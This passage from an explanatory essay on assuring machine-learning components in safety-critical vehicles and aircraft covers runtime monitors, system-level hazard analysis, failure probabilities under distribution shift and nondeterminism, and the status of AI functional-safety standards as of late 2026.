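The difficulty is building a monitor that does not itself depend on learning. An ordinary navigation system can check whether an unmanned aircraft is inside its permitted airspace, and an autonomous shuttle on an isolated track has little traffic to recognise. On a public road, however, a monitor must know where other road users are. Simple emergency braking may be possible to verify, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider it crude and incomplete. They cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, many of which are not forward collisions. Robotaxis in San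 Francisco have also obstructed emergency services dozens of times without necessarily hitting anything. A monitor with learned perception could recognise more of these hazards, but nobody could assure it to the same standard.

The ACAS Xu proofs show that engineers can sometimes be confident in a network without explaining its weights. But the proofs cover only selected properties, so they do not replace an understanding of the whole component.

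Understanding a component also does not guarantee that it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that accidents of modern aircraft have come from wrong or missing requirements, and none from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. Airbus's engineers could read every step of the A330's angle-of-attack procedure and still overlooked what two spikes could do.

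### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, argues that many accidents come from interactions among components that each work as specified. If so, sorting component failures into kinds can distract engineers from the real cause. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that many serious recent failures came from such interactions, and they list Ariane 5 among them.

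Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers operators and organisations as well as machines. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that applied it to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases the analysis revealed previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used the systems.

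Accidents with driverless cars fit this view well. An investigator in Tempe who asked only whether the wrong labels were random or systematic would have missed the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system and the removal of the second operator. Classifying each component's errors would also not have revealed the interaction behind Waymo's school-bus recall.

But the kind of error still determines which repair will work. Anyone analysing interactions also needs to know how components go wrong. A label that is wrong for a tenth of a second can affect a car's path prediction quite differently from one that stays wrong for five seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the wider view of accidents but concentrate on component failures, because they consider current learned components unreliable enough to cause many failures on their own.

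### A probability for a deterministic function

Pai's formula assigns a failure probability to a deterministic function because nobody knows which inputs will come next. Hardware failure rates rest on a similar uncertainty. A wire's structure, current and temperature determine when it breaks, but engineers describe the break as random because they do not know these conditions in enough detail to predict it.

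By this reasoning, ordinary programs have failure probabilities too, and Knight and Leveson measured them for 27 programs. Aviation standards avoid such figures for practical reasons. The failure rates permitted for critical software would be too low to confirm by testing, and it would be hard to defend leaving a known dangerous fault in place because the software still met its permitted rate.

Kläs and colleagues give two reasons to treat learned components differently from ordinary software. Some systematic faults will probably remain whatever the developers do, and good methods exist for estimating how often those faults take effect. Both reasons describe differences of degree. A small network with a reference table, such as one from ACAS Xu, resembles ordinary software in some respects, and a huge program with many known minor bugs resembles a neural network.

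A numerical target can also discourage developers from improving a component once it has met the target. Kläs and colleagues therefore ask for a second argument, that developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For example, an optional warning that helps an operator avoid mistakes could be allowed to fail quite often, since people previously accepted the risk without any warning. Developers who could easily make the warning more reliable would still have to do so. This requirement addresses part of Khlaaf's objection, because developers must search for causes even when the measured failure rate is acceptable.

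### Changes in the inputs

The failure rates of both hardware and learned components depend on the conditions of use. Engineers know many of the conditions that matter for hardware, such as temperature and electrical load. For a neural network that processes camera images, a new style of clothing or an unusual vehicle might matter, and nobody can list every such possibility.

The National Academies explain why learned components are especially sensitive to such changes. Training usually minimises the average error, so it tends to improve performance on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose that a detector errs on 0.1% of inputs in clear weather and 5% in snow. If 1% of its inputs come from snowy weather, the total error rate is

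0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00149.

In a winter when snow makes up 20% of inputs, the rate is 0.0108, about seven times as high, although the detector has not changed.

One remedy is to set a limit for every situation separately. Let P(s) be the probability of situation s and e(s) the error rate in it. Then

P(failure) = Σ P(s) · e(s) ≤ the largest e(s).

If the detector errs on at most 0.2% of inputs in every situation, its total error rate cannot exceed 0.2%, however the weather changes. The National Academies recommend this kind of approach, in which developers collect enough training and test data for each scenario. But by the rule of three, showing an error rate below 0.2% in one scenario with 95% confidence takes 1,500 independent tests without an error, so 200 scenarios would take 300,000 tests.

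The list of scenarios must also be complete, and the mixture of inputs within each one must not change much. Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it also learns from examples. The National Academies warn that nobody can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar objects used in testing resemble those the system will encounter later.

Kläs and colleagues let the probability of inputs outside the tested conditions increase over time, for instance as new road sign designs appear. They assume that the stop-sign detector always fails on such inputs. Under this assumption, once these inputs make up more than 0.002 of the total, nobody can show that the detector meets its failure limit of 0.002, even if it is perfect on all other inputs.

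Deliberate attacks are harder to treat statistically. Researchers have designed small stickers that make a classifier misread a traffic sign. An attacker looks for inputs that the network gets wrong, so their frequency in past traffic is a poor guide to the danger. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2019) argues that cybersecurity risks in general have no well-defined, measurable probability. This limits the statistical approach for ordinary programs as much as for learned ones.

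### Are models deterministic in practice?

Ladkin was replying to Bruce Hunter, who thought it too early to dismiss machine-learning failures as just software or systematic failures. Hunter did see a resemblance, since machine-learning failures have deterministic causes in the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin asked whether he was sure the causes were deterministic. A network performs trillions of floating-point calculations, and Ladkin doubted that anyone could determine the effect of the rounding errors.

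An effect can be unpredictable without being random. Rounding follows fixed rules, so a computer that performs the same operations on the same numbers in the same order gets the same result every time. A network run this way repeats its errors exactly, even if no engineer could have predicted them.

Parallel processors can break this repeatability. They divide a long sum among many circuits, and if the partial results are added in a different order, the rounded total may differ slightly. The difference rarely matters when one answer scores well above the others. But if a classifier gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.5000001 and "bicycle" a score of 0.4999999, a tiny change can reverse the result. In a language model, one changed word can alter the rest of the output.

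Shared servers create a similar problem because they process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order of the calculations. The same question may get different answers depending on how busy the server is. Developers can prevent this with software that keeps the order constant, though it often runs somewhat slower. This is easier in a car's or an aircraft's own computer, where engineers control the hardware and the workload, than on a public server.

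Language models also often choose words partly by chance. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the program picks one at random according to these probabilities. Developers can avoid the resulting variation by always choosing the most probable word, or by starting the random number generator from the same value each time.

Pai's formula still works for a component with random outputs, but w(x), the marker for a wrong answer, becomes the probability of a wrong answer to input x. It can then take any value between 0 and 1. Two components with the same average can behave very differently:

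| Component | Error rate, one run | Error rate, majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong on 10% of inputs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong one time in ten on every input | 0.1 | 0.028 |

The second row assumes that errors in the three runs are independent and that the vote fails when at least two runs are wrong. Repeating the same test inputs can distinguish the two components, which running each input once cannot do. Testers of a model with random outputs therefore need repeated runs as well as a wide range of inputs.

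Hunter raised another condition, whether developers freeze the network after checking it or let it keep learning. A network that learns in service can acquire new systematic faults, and its answer to a given input may change. Earlier test results then no longer describe the network. Ladkin recalled that NASA had seen some hope of analysing fixed networks mathematically, but no hope of analysing those that kept changing. Yet the changing networks had worked best, for example in research on propulsion-controlled aircraft.

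Some of the disagreement about determinism comes from different uses of the word. Khlaaf calls learned models non-deterministic, and *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page on its European working group for AI in aviation, refers to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Pai, whose work has informed the same group, calls a fixed model deterministic. Khlaaf and the working group may mean that nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its design, which is compatible with Pai's definition. A standard needs to separate the two meanings, because an unpredictable component can still give the same output every time it receives the same input, and repeating a test on that input then reveals nothing new.

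### Standards and proposed rules at the end of 2026

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its software techniques and does not recommend it for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The standard's explanation describes AI that predicts faults, corrects them or helps with maintenance, so Braband and Schäbe argue that the advice does not cover a learned function in the control system itself. This reading is plausible, but it does not mean that the standard approves such functions. Braband and Schäbe add that the standard requires predictable behaviour, which a learned function would have to show statistically.

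The ISO/IEC report of 2024 keeps the division into random hardware failures and systematic failures, and extends the list of measures against systematic failures to cover machine learning. It also proposes three classes of AI technology:

| Class | Can developers show that the technology is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards |
| II | Yes, with existing standards and additional methods |
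| III | No, because no suitable methods are known |

One component can contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while the trained network more likely belongs to Class II or III. The classes depend on which methods are available, so engineers can assign an element to a class without first agreeing on whether a model error is random.

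The report combines the classes with levels of use. Level A covers AI inside a running safety system, and Level B covers AI used only to develop one. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At Level D, it has no effect on the safety function because the designers have isolated it. Class III technology is acceptable only at Level D. Pai's sign detector would probably be at Level C, because it is only an extra safeguard.

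The 2024 report offers guidance but no binding requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI used to develop safety functions. Developers will have to use it with the existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

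European aviation rules are also still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and apply to supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA plans to deal with reinforcement learning and generative AI later. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) adds that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. An EASA (2026) paper for a September conference still listed the first proposal as a proposed amendment.

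The American organisation SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE opened the draft to public comment in August 2025, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). A slide presentation from the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In early December 2026 the standard was still a draft, and the new target was 31 December.

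| Document | Scope | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Industrial equipment | Published; advises against AI for fault correction at SIL 2 to 4 |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Safety of intended functions in cars | Published |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and functional safety | Published as guidance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Part 3 | Examples for the successor to TR 5469 | Committee draft, April 2026 |
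| EASA's AI specifications | AI in European aviation | Proposal, September 2026 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft systems | Draft, December 2026 |

EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information and use cases for the joint standard by the end of June 2027. A separate report, due at the same time, will examine what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.
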